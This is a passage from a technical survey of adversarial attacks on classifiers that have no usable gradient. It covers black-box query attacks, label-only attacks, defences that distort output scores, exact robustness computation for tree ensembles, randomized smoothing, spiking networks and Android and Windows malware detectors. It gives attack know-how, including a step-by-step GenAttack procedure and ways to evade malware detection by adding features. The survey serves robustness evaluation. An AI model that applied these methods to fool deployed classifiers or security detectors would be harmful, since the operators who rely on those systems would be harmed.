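In this form x appears only inside p. Differentiating with respect to x therefore acts on p, which is smooth, and leaves f alone. The derivative of p(y − x) is p(y − x) · (y − x)/σ², and (y − x)/σ² equals u/σ. Substituting gives:

∇f_σ(x) = E[ f(x + σu) u ] / σ

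The function f may be flat nearly everywhere, jump, or call an outside program. It only has to return numbers whose averages exist. Since u averages to zero, subtracting f(x) from each measurement leaves the expected result unchanged and makes it less noisy. Pairing x + σu with x − σu, as NES does, has a similar effect. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, derive the same identity. (Their middle lines contain a wrong sign and a wrong power of the noise scale, but the result is correct.)

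Estimating the smoothed system's gradient from outputs is different from averaging the system's own gradients over noise, as expectation over transformation does. If the system's output f(x) jumps as x changes, the average of its gradients differs from the gradient of the smoothed function, because the gradient at each noisy point leaves out the jumps. For the rounding filter, h(x) = ceil(10x)/10, the gradient is zero at almost every point, so its average over any number of random points is also zero. But the smoothed filter has a slope of about 1 if the noise is wide enough.

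### Step size, and the disagreement it explains

A central difference takes the outputs at two points, one on either side of x, and divides the difference between them by the distance between the points. For the filter at x = 0.43, we can calculate how far apart the points need to be.

| Step | Points queried | Outputs | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.42 and 0.44 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
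| 0.05 | 0.38 and 0.48 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.08 | 0.35 and 0.51 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.25 |

With a step of 0.01, both points fall on the same flat stretch, and the estimate is as useless as the true derivative. A step of 0.05 puts the points exactly one rounding interval apart, so one jump always falls between them and the estimate is always 1. With a step of 0.08, the upper point, 0.51, is itself an adversarial example, because it is within the budget and the filter rejects it.

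Random noise softens this threshold without removing it. At 0.43, the smoothed filter has a slope of about 1.00 for σ = 0.05 but only 0.04 for σ = 0.01. The smaller slope is hard to detect because a pair of queries at σ = 0.01 gives different answers only if the noise exceeds three standard deviations. This happens 0.27% of the time, so 100 pairs give an estimate of exactly zero about three times in four.

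Step size also explains why two papers appear to disagree about whether input transformations stop black-box attacks. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, dismissed thermometer encoding and Guo and colleagues' image transformations, arguing that such changes to the input do not affect black-box attacks. Alzantot and colleagues wrote that black-box attacks which estimate gradients "cannot be directly applied" when the input passes through a non-differentiable transformation. They reported that ZOO succeeded on only 8% of ImageNet images against bit-depth reduction and on none against JPEG compression.

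Both claims are too general. An attack that sees only outputs doesn't need a derivative, but its queries must be far enough apart to cross some jumps. ZOO's queries rarely are, because it changes numbers by a small amount and, in its basic form, one at a time. Suppose δ = 0.0001 and the system rounds each colour channel to eight levels. If pixel values are evenly spread, a probe of one number crosses a rounding boundary about 0.14% of the time and otherwise gives an estimate of exactly zero. NES or SPSA with the same step would change all 268,203 numbers of an Inception-v3 image together, and about 375 of them would cross a boundary. The system's output would then usually change, though the estimate would be very noisy. At δ = 0.01, about 37,500 would cross.

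The ZOO results are also weaker evidence about rounding than they seem. ZOO succeeded on only 18% of images against the same classifier with no defence, so the transformations did not cause most of its failures. Uesato and colleagues compared SPSA with NES and ZOO and thought the choice of gradient-free method relatively unimportant. That may be true of smooth networks, but when the input is rounded first, a method that changes one pixel slightly is likely to perform very differently from one that changes every pixel.

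### Searching without a slope

Random search does not compute or estimate gradients. It proposes a change, queries the system once, and keeps the change only if the loss moves in the attacker's favor. Where the loss is flat, the attack wastes queries but does not move in a wrong direction. Square Attack, the black-box member of AutoAttack, changes square patches at random positions. Its ℓ∞ version sets the pixels in a square to the limit of the allowed change, and these large steps suit it to attacking components that round. Javeri and colleagues found that it succeeded on 99.47% of images against an undefended ImageNet network, after 134 queries on average, with changes of up to 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries.

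GenAttack, the method of Alzantot and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm, which maintains a small population of candidates and breeds the better ones. It needs scores, and for a chosen target label it works as follows:

1. Make six copies of the image, each with random noise inside the budget.
2. Query the system on each copy. A copy's fitness is the logarithm of the target label's probability minus the logarithm of the other labels' combined probability.
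3. Keep the fittest copy unchanged, and stop if the system gives it the target label.
4. Replace each of the others with a "child" of two copies, chosen at random with a preference for fitter ones. Each pixel comes from one parent or the other.
5. Add random changes to some of the child's pixels, bring it back inside the budget, and return to step 2.

On CIFAR-10 the random changes could be as large as the whole budget, and the attack worked through non-differentiable transformations without modification. On ImageNet with no transformation, it reached the target label on 100% of images, with a median of 11,081 queries. With bit-depth reduction, it succeeded on 95% of images, with a median of 16,301 queries. With JPEG compression, it succeeded on 89%, with a median of 23,822 queries, but the budget was 0.15, three times that of the other two tests and almost five times the usual 8/255.

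Total variance minimisation is random, so GenAttack averaged each candidate's fitness over 32 queries. It succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 0.15, with a median of 5,888 averaged evaluations, or about 188,000 queries. An attack counted as successful only if the system gave the target label three times in a row. The classifier had not been retrained for the transformation, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 80% to 40% when the transformation was applied, so it was an easier target than the defence its designers intended.

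### Attacks that see only the label

When a system returns only its decision, its output is the hardest kind of step function to attack, flat everywhere except at the boundary between labels. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the system already gets wrong, usually one very different from the original. It takes random steps that bring the image closer to the original, accepting only those that leave the label wrong. The image therefore moves along the boundary towards the nearest image with a wrong label.

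HopSkipJump, published by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright in 2020, makes the walk less random. It first finds a point on the boundary by binary search along the line between the original image and a misclassified one. It then queries random points near that boundary point, weights the direction to each by +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and averages the results. This is the smoothing identity again, with the label as f, and it estimates which direction leads deeper into the misclassified region. The attack steps in that direction, returns to the boundary by binary search toward the original, and repeats.

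Ilyas and colleagues estimated a score from labels alone. They add noise to copies of an image and measure the share that the system misclassifies. This share changes gradually even though each label changes abruptly, so it can replace the missing score in the NES formula. However, if they use 50 copies to estimate each share, every measurement requires 50 queries instead of one.

Tramèr and colleagues note that label-only attacks can do as well as gradient attacks if they run until they converge, which can take very long. Alzantot and colleagues calculated that the Boundary Attack needed about 72 times as many queries as GenAttack on an undefended ImageNet network, which would be around 800,000 queries per image.

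### How cost grows with the size of the input

Suppose a random-direction method estimates the gradient g of a loss that is linear over the region searched, for an input of d numbers. One random direction u gives the estimate (g·u)u, which equals g on average but has a mean squared error of (d + 1) times the squared length of g. Averaging over m directions divides that mean squared error by m, so the typical error falls to the length of g only when m is about as large as d. This takes roughly as many queries as measuring every derivative separately.

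An attack can succeed with a much less accurate gradient estimate. An estimate from 50 random directions on an Inception-v3 image is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, at an angle of about 89.2°, but on average it has a small component in the right direction, which accumulates over many steps. NES saves queries by taking many inaccurate steps that each use few queries. *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI*, a summary for general readers by its designers at labsix, says that NES needs a hundredth to a thousandth as many queries as earlier methods.

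Attackers also make d smaller. GenAttack searches for a pattern on a coarse grid, 96 pixels across, and enlarges it to the size of the image, so that one number controls several neighbouring pixels. Together with gradually reducing the mutation size, this lowered the median number of queries on Inception-v3 from 97,493 to 11,081. The smaller search helps only if coarse patterns can fool the system. If a component reacts only to single pixels, the smaller search might miss adversarial examples that the full one would find.

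Alzantot and colleagues' figures allow a comparison on one network, Inception-v3, at a budget of 0.05 with a chosen target label.

| Attack | Needs to see | Queries per step | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | scores | 2 for each number probed | 2,611,456 (on the 18% it fooled) |
| NES | scores | 2 for each random direction | 14,737 |
| GenAttack | scores | 6, one for each candidate | 11,081 |
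| Boundary Attack | label | about 1 for each proposal | roughly 800,000 |

The counts for ZOO and GenAttack are medians over successful attacks only, so they leave out images on which the attack used all its allowed queries and failed. Square Attack's figure of 134 queries isn't comparable with these counts, because any wrong label counted as a success in that test.

Uesato and colleagues argue that a designer who makes a network non-differentiable gives up the practical use of adversarial training, one of the few training methods known to make networks more robust. Adversarial training needs fresh adversarial examples at every step, and gradient-free methods are orders of magnitude slower at producing them.

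### JPEG and k-winners-take-all

Transfer attacks need fewer queries to the target than any of these, because they search on another model and query the target only to check the result. Uesato and colleagues tested how well a transfer attack measures robustness, using JPEG compression at quality 75 in front of an ImageNet classifier. They built adversarial images with PGD against the bare classifier, changing each pixel by at most 2/255. The bare classifier got none of these images right, and with compression it got 15% right. They then ran SPSA against the compression and classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%. Athalye and colleagues had already broken the same kind of defence with a substitute derivative, so results from two quite different methods indicate that JPEG gave no protection against an attacker who takes it into account.

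The gap was much larger for a defence with no non-differentiable step. The high-level guided denoiser, a neural network that cleans images before classification, had won a competition against more than 100 attacks. It kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet under a transfer attack at the same budget, but accuracy fell to 0% when Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier as a single network. They argue that a transfer attack may fail however long it runs, because the best adversarial example for one model need not fool another. Tramèr and colleagues add that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can rarely refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy.

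Tramèr and colleagues studied k-winners-take-all, the defence that replaces the ReLU with a discontinuous function. Its designers had evaluated it partly with transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest black-box attacks. The designers claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, of 13.1% for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

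PGD with 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original test, seemed to find adversarial examples by chance, and the loss rose and fell without a trend. A plot showed that the loss around an image consisted of small plateaus, with jumps even where the input had changed by less than 0.1%. PGD was therefore following gradients that were correct on each plateau but irrelevant a short distance away.

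Tramèr and colleagues then estimated the slope over a wider region. At each of 100 steps, they used 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation equal to the whole perturbation budget. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone keeps accuracy at 47% under the same budget, so adding the new component apparently destroyed the robustness gained from that training.

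It is not entirely clear how the successful attack worked. The text describes finite differences of the loss, but the printed formula averages backpropagated gradients at the noisy points. That average would leave out the jumps. The formula also divides by the noise scale, which makes sense for finite differences but not for gradients, so a misprint seems the most likely explanation. Anyone repeating the test should use differences of the loss.

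### Preprocessing that hides the attacker's changes

Black-box attacks don't need derivatives, but image preprocessing can still make them less effective. Most published tests ran these attacks on a neural network alone, whereas deployed systems usually crop, resize or compress the image first. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that a single preprocessor in front of a classifier made leading label-only attacks up to seven times less effective.

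They attribute this to invariance, meaning that different inputs become the same image after preprocessing. Suppose a service shrinks a picture from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 224 × 224 by keeping one pixel from each neighbourhood. Under 5% of the pixels then reach the classifier. If a random change is equally strong everywhere, about 95% of its squared size falls on dropped pixels, so the attacker will appear to need a much larger change in a test that measures all of it. A white-box attack would avoid this problem because the gradient shows which pixels are kept.

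Sitawarin and colleagues designed attacks that take a known preprocessor into account, and these did better than attacks that ignored it. They also devised an extraction attack that identifies a service's preprocessors from its outputs, so keeping the preprocessing secret offers limited protection. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* took a similar approach to image resizing. It ran a label-only attack on the scaling step, its defences and the classifier as one system, and found most existing scaling defences ineffective.

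Attacks that ignore preprocessing still appear in current work. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that take a screenshot and return the coordinates to click. JPEG compression at quality 75 or a slight blur reduced the attack's success on one such model, OS-Atlas, from 75.07% to below 21%, and attacks aimed at a specific wrong location succeeded less than 5% of the time. The attack had been optimised without either step. *MissClick* states that the result does not establish robustness against an attack optimised through the preprocessing, and such an attack would probably do better, given the history of JPEG as a defence. Compression also lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.20% to 79.25%.

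### Coarse and noisy answers

A system's owner can also limit what an attacker learns from the outputs. Ilyas and colleagues distinguished three restrictions that real services impose: a limit on queries, scores for only the top few labels, and labels without scores. Rounding the scores is a milder restriction. If a service reports whole percentages, a change of a tenth of a point in a probability usually does not show. The rounding filter causes the same problem at the input, and a larger step helps in both cases for the same reason. Tramèr and colleagues give the extreme case of an undefended network whose final scores are rounded extremely finely. Its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, yet finite differences would work almost as well as without the rounding.

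When a service shows only the top labels, Ilyas and colleagues start from an image of the target class and gradually change it into the picture they want to disguise, keeping the target among the reported labels throughout. They used this method against a commercial image classifier.

Khan and colleagues proposed adding random noise to the scores. On 100 ImageNet images, noise with variance 0.0001 cut the success rate of NES from 100% to 73%, and variance 0.01 cut it to 2%. Noise with a variance of one millionth, too little to affect the classifier's accuracy, blocked ZOO. Averaging up to 100 answers did not help ZOO, but a white-box attack that averaged over the same noise succeeded.

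ZOO's small step probably explains much of this. A central difference divides the noise in the scores by the distance between the two queries. If the loss were simply the score, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would produce an error of about 7 in a slope measured with δ = 0.0001, but only 0.014 with δ = 0.05. An attacker who kept the smaller step would have to repeat each query 250,000 times to get the same improvement by averaging, so 100 repeats were unlikely to be enough. Khan and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about attacks with tiny steps than about black-box attacks in general. Noise too small to change the label also has little effect on a label-only attack, except close to the boundary.

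Randomness can help an attacker who can submit the same image many times, as with the diffusion purifiers. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier that draws random numbers to compute each score. Trying a few thousand random changes brought its accuracy on handwritten digits below 50%. The changes mattered little, because the system misclassified even unmodified images 5% to 10% of the time.

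### Gradient Confusion

Attackers can average out noise because it has no preferred direction. The Gradient Confusion Defense, which Javeri and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces noise with a deliberate bias. It wraps an existing classifier and alters the probabilities the classifier returns. For each input, it searches for probabilities close to the original ones, with the same top label, that make the gradient an attacker would infer point as far as possible from the real gradient. This search requires the derivatives of the classifier's scores and adds about 15% to the running time. The same input always receives the same probabilities, so an attacker can't remove the bias by averaging repeated queries.

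Javeri and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 images from each data set, with a budget of 0.05 for the ℓ∞ attacks and a limit of 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the success rates of two score-based attacks, Square Attack from 99.38% to 30.71% and SignAttack from 98.97% to 14.53%. On ImageNet, with a different type of network, Square Attack's success rate fell from 97.90% to 33.83%. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same because the defence never changes the top label.

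The last property is also the defence's clearest limit. A label-only attack receives the same answers with or without the wrapper, so the defence cannot affect it. Javeri and colleagues tested only attacks that use scores, reasoning that these are generally stronger and need fewer queries. That reasoning is fair for an attacker limited to 1,000 queries, but one with several hundred thousand would ignore the scores and use a label-only attack.

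The adaptive tests of Gradient Confusion add little. One averaged ten answers to each query, which can't help when all ten are identical, and succeeded on 24.04% of ImageNet images. The other, Pendulum, reverses direction when progress stalls, and succeeded on 30.12%. Plain Square Attack had already reached 33.83% on the same type of network, which is the better estimate of the worst case among the attacks tested. The success rate against AAA, an older defence that also alters the returned scores, rose from 26.74% under plain Square Attack to 40.53% under Pendulum. Gradient Confusion still performs better than AAA, but nobody has yet reported an attack designed around its bias.

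Its own measurements suggest where such an attack might start. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction revealed by the altered scores differed by an average of 25° to 28° from the one revealed without the defence. At least locally, a step that is 28° off still makes 88% of the progress of a perfect one. Successful Square Attacks on CIFAR-10 used an average of only 11 of the 1,000 queries allowed. The failed attacks seem to have got stuck on misleading scores early on rather than run out of queries, so an attack that occasionally checked its progress using only the label might recover.

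Changing the probabilities is also a drawback for people who rely on them. Javeri and colleagues limited the total change to 0.5, but the average on ImageNet was 0.58 and the largest was 1.25, perhaps because the method rescales the probabilities after applying the limit.

A tester who owns the system can test the underlying model directly by removing such a wrapper, reading the scores before rounding and fixing the random numbers. The accuracy measured with the wrapper on applies only to attacks by an outsider with the stated number of queries.

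### What a failed search leaves open

Even without such defences, a black-box attack that finds nothing gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. As a control, Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose gradients they had no reason to distrust. The network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, so a tester who used only SPSA would have overstated its robustness by at least four percentage points. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on 0.2% of images.

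The error can be much larger when the attack is allowed few queries. The attack that broke k-winners-take-all evaluated the network about two million times per image, 2,000 times the limit in the Gradient Confusion tests. A robust accuracy measured with a black-box attack therefore means little unless the number of queries is also reported.

Slow systems are harder to test this way because each query takes longer. PixelDefend, one such system, had 75% accuracy under a transfer attack. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to reduce that to about 10%. They acknowledged that the attack took a lot of computation and that a longer search might have found more adversarial examples, so PixelDefend's running time limited the test as well as attackers.

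## Models with no gradient at all, where the exact answer can sometimes be computed, 2016 to 2026

A failed attack usually doesn't show whether a better one would have succeeded. For some models built entirely from discrete steps, a tester can compute the exact size of the smallest change that alters the output, because the number of different cases is finite and software can rule out most of them in bulk. This settles the question and also shows how much other attacks miss.

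The best-studied models with no gradient are tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees and use the sign of the total to choose the label. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the common types.

### Boxes, and an example with two trees

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes, one for each leaf, or end point, of the tree. With several trees, the inputs that reach the same leaf in every tree lie where those leaves' boxes overlap, which is also a box. The sum of the trees' outputs is constant inside it, so the size of the smallest successful change is the distance from the original input to the nearest box with a wrong label.

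Suppose an ensemble has two input numbers and two trees:

- Tree A gives −2 if x₁ ≤ 7 and x₂ ≤ 5 (leaf A1), +2 if x₁ ≤ 7 and x₂ > 5 (leaf A2), and +2 if x₁ > 7 (leaf A3).
- Tree B gives −3 if x₁ ≤ 4 (leaf B1) and +1 if x₁ > 4 (leaf B2).

The input is (2, 2), and the size of a change is the larger of the changes to the two numbers.

| Leaves | Box | Total | Distance from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
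| A1, B1 | x₁ ≤ 4, x₂ ≤ 5 | −5 | 0 |
| A1, B2 | 4 < x₁ ≤ 7, x₂ ≤ 5 | −1 | 2 |
| A2, B1 | x₁ ≤ 4, x₂ > 5 | −1 | 3 |
| A2, B2 | 4 < x₁ ≤ 7, x₂ > 5 | +3 | 3 |
| A3, B1 | empty | none | none |
| A3, B2 | x₁ > 7 | +3 | 5 |

Only two boxes have a positive total, and the nearer one is 3 away. No change of 3 or less flips the label, but moving to (5, 5.1), a change of 3.1, does. The table therefore provides both an attack and a proof of robustness to changes of up to 3, although the gradient is zero wherever it exists.

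Listing every box soon becomes impractical, because K trees with N leaves each have up to Nᴷ combinations. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every ensemble. The proof turns each clause of a logical formula into a tree that outputs a large negative value when the clause is false. The sum of the trees' outputs can be positive only if some assignment makes every clause true.

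Their practical method is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which minimises a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. A solver discards large groups of combinations at once by showing that none of them can beat the best answer so far. The program for the two trees is short:

1. Use one variable for each threshold. Let p₄ be 1 if x₁ ≤ 4, p₇ be 1 if x₁ ≤ 7, and q₅ be 1 if x₂ ≤ 5; otherwise they are 0. Require p₄ ≤ p₇, since a number that is at most 4 is also at most 7.
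2. Use one variable for each leaf, equal to 1 if the input reaches it. Require a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1 and b₁ + b₂ = 1.
3. Tie the leaves to the thresholds: a₃ = 1 − p₇, a₁ ≤ q₅ ≤ 1 − a₂, and b₁ = p₄.
4. Require the label to flip: −2a₁ + 2a₂ + 2a₃ − 3b₁ + b₂ ≥ 0.
5. Minimise d, where d ≥ 2(1 − p₄) + 3(1 − p₇) and d ≥ 3(1 − q₅).

The answer is d = 3, with a₂ and b₂ equal to 1. A tester can also fix the budget and ask only whether any successful change fits within it. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that this yes-or-no problem may be much easier. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver finds that the constraints have no solution, no adversarial example exists.

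Kantchelian and colleagues applied the method to 100 images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6. Boosted trees and random forests misclassified images after smaller changes than any other model tested, despite being about as accurate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the minimum change for the trees was exact, while the figure for the neural network came from PGD and may be too high. However, the researchers also computed the exact minimum for a model made of linear pieces, and that model was clearly more robust than the trees.

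They then trained a boosted ensemble on more than 11 million altered images, each with at most 28 changed pixels. The solver was still running on this model after a day, so they reported the smallest change it had found in an hour. By that measure, the training made the model harder to fool by changing a few pixels but easier to fool by making small changes to many. The second finding is more reliable, because an unfinished search can only overestimate the smallest change that fools the model.

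### Searching neighbouring leaves

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes an attack that is faster than exact methods but does not guarantee an exact answer. The attack starts from an input that the ensemble misclassifies. At each step, it considers every valid combination of leaves that differs from the current one in a single tree. Among the combinations that still give a wrong label, it moves to the one nearest the original input. It stops when no such change brings it closer.

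In the example, suppose the attack starts at (7.1, 2), in the box for A3 and B2. A label-only attack that takes small steps gets stuck there, because lowering x₁ below 7 restores the original label unless x₂ is already above 5, and raising x₂ brings the point no closer to the original. The attack would report a minimum distance of about 5. Swapping one leaf, A3 for A2, reaches the box at distance 3 in one move, even though x₁ and x₂ have to change together.

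The search can still stop too early. On boosted trees for MNIST handwritten digits, with 200 trees per class, it found changes averaging 2.07 times the exact minimum. It took 0.237 seconds per image, compared with 375 seconds for the exact method.

Verification methods compute a lower bound on the smallest successful change, a size below which no change can succeed. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) builds a graph that has a point for each leaf and connects leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, the whole set shares a common region, so each possible output of the ensemble corresponds to a set of mutually connected leaves, one from each tree. Merging a few trees at a time gives the lower bound. According to *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), each merge is exponentially harder than the last, and the method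 stalls after a few steps.

### How much black-box attacks overestimate

Researchers can use the exact minimum change to measure the error of attacks that use only a model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues compared two label-only attacks, HopSkipJump and SignOPT, with Cube, a random search that uses scores and sets a few input values at a time to the limit of the allowed change. The table gives the average change each attack found, divided by the average exact minimum. All input values run from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the largest change to any one value.

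| Boosted trees trained on | Input numbers | Exact minimum | Leaf search | Cube | HopSkipJump | SignOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer records | 10 | 0.222 | 1.06 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Particle-physics data (HIGGS) | 28 | 0.004 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Web spam | 254 | 0.0008 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 29 | 16 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.014 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 13.9 |
| MNIST, trained for robustness | 784 | 0.270 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

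On the ordinary MNIST model, HopSkipJump needed an average change of 0.117, while the average exact minimum was under 0.017. A tester with a budget of 0.05 who relied on the attack alone could have wrongly concluded that the model was fairly robust. The overestimate was far smaller on the ensemble trained for robustness and almost disappeared on the smallest data set. A black-box attack is therefore least reliable on fragile models with many inputs, where wrongly passing a model does the most harm.

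Some of the gap comes from the set-up. The label-only attacks started from one wrong input each, while Cube and the leaf search started from 20. The exact averages for MNIST and HIGGS also cover only 50 inputs, while those for the attacks cover 500. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a factor of eight or more. These ratios apply to trees and may not hold for a neural network behind a JPEG filter. But an exact minimum is rarely available for such a system, so the tree results are the best published guide to how wrong a black-box search can be.

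### Nearest neighbours

A classifier that copies the label of the closest stored example also divides the input space into regions, one for each example. If s and t are stored examples, a point x is at least as close to s as to t when ‖x − s‖² ≤ ‖x − t‖². The squared terms in x cancel, leaving a linear condition, so each region has flat sides. Finding the point in a region nearest to a given input is a standard optimisation problem. Solving it for every stored example whose label differs from the input's predicted label, and taking the smallest distance, gives the exact minimum perturbation. If the classifier takes a vote among k neighbours, there is a region for every possible set of k neighbours, and the number of regions quickly becomes unmanageable.

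Yang and colleagues developed an attack based on this division into regions. Its approximate version searches only regions that contain training examples. When Zhang and colleagues tried that version on tree ensembles, it found changes averaging 0.983 on the ordinary MNIST model, about 70 times the exact minimum. Very few regions in such a model contain a training image, so the search skipped most of them.

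### A guarantee from queries alone

Randomised smoothing gives up the original model in order to get a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a new one, g. For an input x, g returns the label that f gives most often when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to x. Suppose the most common label has probability at least p_A and no other label has probability above p_B. Then g returns the same label for every input within distance R of x, where

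R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies, and distance is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With two labels, the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

To see why, suppose an attacker moves x by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the top label to a share p_A of the original cloud, this share falls most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), so for every such classifier the share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

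The argument holds for any f, including one that rounds its input, makes random choices or calls an outside program. The rounding filter used earlier accepts any value up to 0.5, and its input was 0.43. With σ = 0.05, it accepts a noisy copy of that input with probability Φ(1.4), or 91.9%, so R = 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.07. This equals the distance from the input to the threshold and lies between the budgets of 0.06 and 0.08, for which PGD gave the same result.

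The radius matches the original filter only because that filter has a single threshold. If it also rejected values between 0.440 and 0.441, a change of just over 0.01 would defeat it. Few noisy copies would land in such a narrow strip, so R would drop only slightly, to about 0.067. The guarantee would still be correct for the smoothed filter, because the strip cannot change its vote, but it would be badly wrong for the original. An operator who certifies g therefore has to deploy g, which means running the system many times on each input and taking the vote.

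A tester can only estimate the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each input to guess the most common label, then another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on that label's probability, with a 0.1% chance of error per input. If the bound did not exceed one half, the procedure abstained. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the procedure can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

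Accuracy also suffers. The ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 got 67% of clean images right, and 49% were both right and certified at radius 0.5. To certify a radius of 3, Cohen and colleagues had to raise σ to 1, which lowered accuracy to 44%, with 12% certified at that radius. These radii are small by the measure used in most attack tests, which usually allow every number in an image to change by up to eight brightness steps. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers, so a radius of 0.5 protects against changing all of them by about a third of a step.

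The base classifier must also work well on noisy inputs, which is why Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. A tester who wraps an existing component without retraining it may get a certificate that covers almost nothing. Later researchers have devised smoothing for regions of other shapes, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also describes work on the method's limits. *CEAR* (2026) still uses smoothing, applying it to an ensemble of networks and abstaining when confidence is too low.

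### Quantised and spiking networks

A quantised network restricts its weights and intermediate values to a few levels, to save memory and power. A spiking network sends pulses between its units. In the common leaky integrate-and-fire design, a unit's stored charge at time t is Uₜ = βUₜ₋₁ + Xₜ, where β sets how much charge remains from the previous step and Xₜ is the incoming signal. The unit fires when its charge passes a threshold, then resets.

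The firing of a spiking neuron, like rounding, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so designers who train spiking networks directly use a substitute derivative on the backward pass. An attacker can use the same substitute, but one that works well enough for training may not lead to the worst input within a perturbation budget.

Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked four spiking networks that find objects in photographs. One of them, EMS-YOLO, behaved unusually when they used PGD to minimise its total confidence in its detections. Ten steps with a budget of 8/255 cut its accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042, yet it still reported 71% as many objects as before, nearly all of them wrong. A stronger version with 100 steps removed 89% of the detections and left an accuracy of 0.056.

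Kang and Baek argue that gradient masking does not explain this. They report that attacks built on other models had no effect, and that the share of detections removed rises with the number of steps. But their figures suggest that the ten-step attack searched poorly. It removed 75% of detections at a budget of 2/255 but only 29% at 8/255, even though the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. The difference in accuracy between 0.042 and 0.056 means little, since accuracy on clean images varied by up to 0.03 between runs. The substitute derivative was clearly enough to destroy the network's accuracy. Kang and Baek also suggest that the surviving false detections are a property of spiking hardware, but this is much less certain because only one model was affected.

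### Malware detectors

In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) studied Drebin, an Android malware detector that describes each app by more than a million yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for permission to send text messages. Removing a feature may stop the malware from working, so they allowed the attacker only to add features, for instance by requesting unused permissions or inserting code that never runs. Their attack used PGD, rounded each feature back to 0 or 1, and counted how many had changed.

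Drebin's standard classifier is linear. It adds up a weight for each feature present and flags the app if the total is zero or more. If the attacker can add features independently, sorting the absent features by weight gives the exact minimum number of additions needed to evade detection. The attacker adds the feature with the most negative weight, then the next, until the total falls below zero. For example, if the total is 1.0 and the most negative weights available are −0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, the attacker needs two additions. In practice, features often depend on one another. A defender can also delete code that never runs before extracting the features, which forces the attacker to alter code that does run.

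*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) combines a neural network with rounding to detect Windows malware from 2,381 features. The detector runs the network ten times with random parts switched off to measure uncertainty, then rounds the features to eight, six or four bits, using fewer when it is less certain. Programs it classifies with less certainty also get a second analysis based on raw properties of the file. The average success rate of five gradient attacks fell from about 71% to 34%.

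To rule out gradient masking, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi ran three further attacks. The range for the five gradient attacks was 31.2% to 37.2%.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Query limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 2,847 | 5,000 |
| HopSkipJump | 18.7% | 1,923 | 3,000 |
| BPDA with averaging | 31.5% | 38 | 50 |

They conclude that the consistent results show "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". They reason that masked gradients would let black-box attacks do better than gradient attacks. But black-box attacks also do worse when they run out of queries, and the query limits here were low. Measuring every feature's slope once, at two queries per feature, would take 4,762 queries. HopSkipJump used 100 to 632 queries per round in the tree experiments, so 3,000 queries would allow about 5 to 30 rounds. The attack that broke k-winners-take-all used 400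 times as many queries as the higher limit here.

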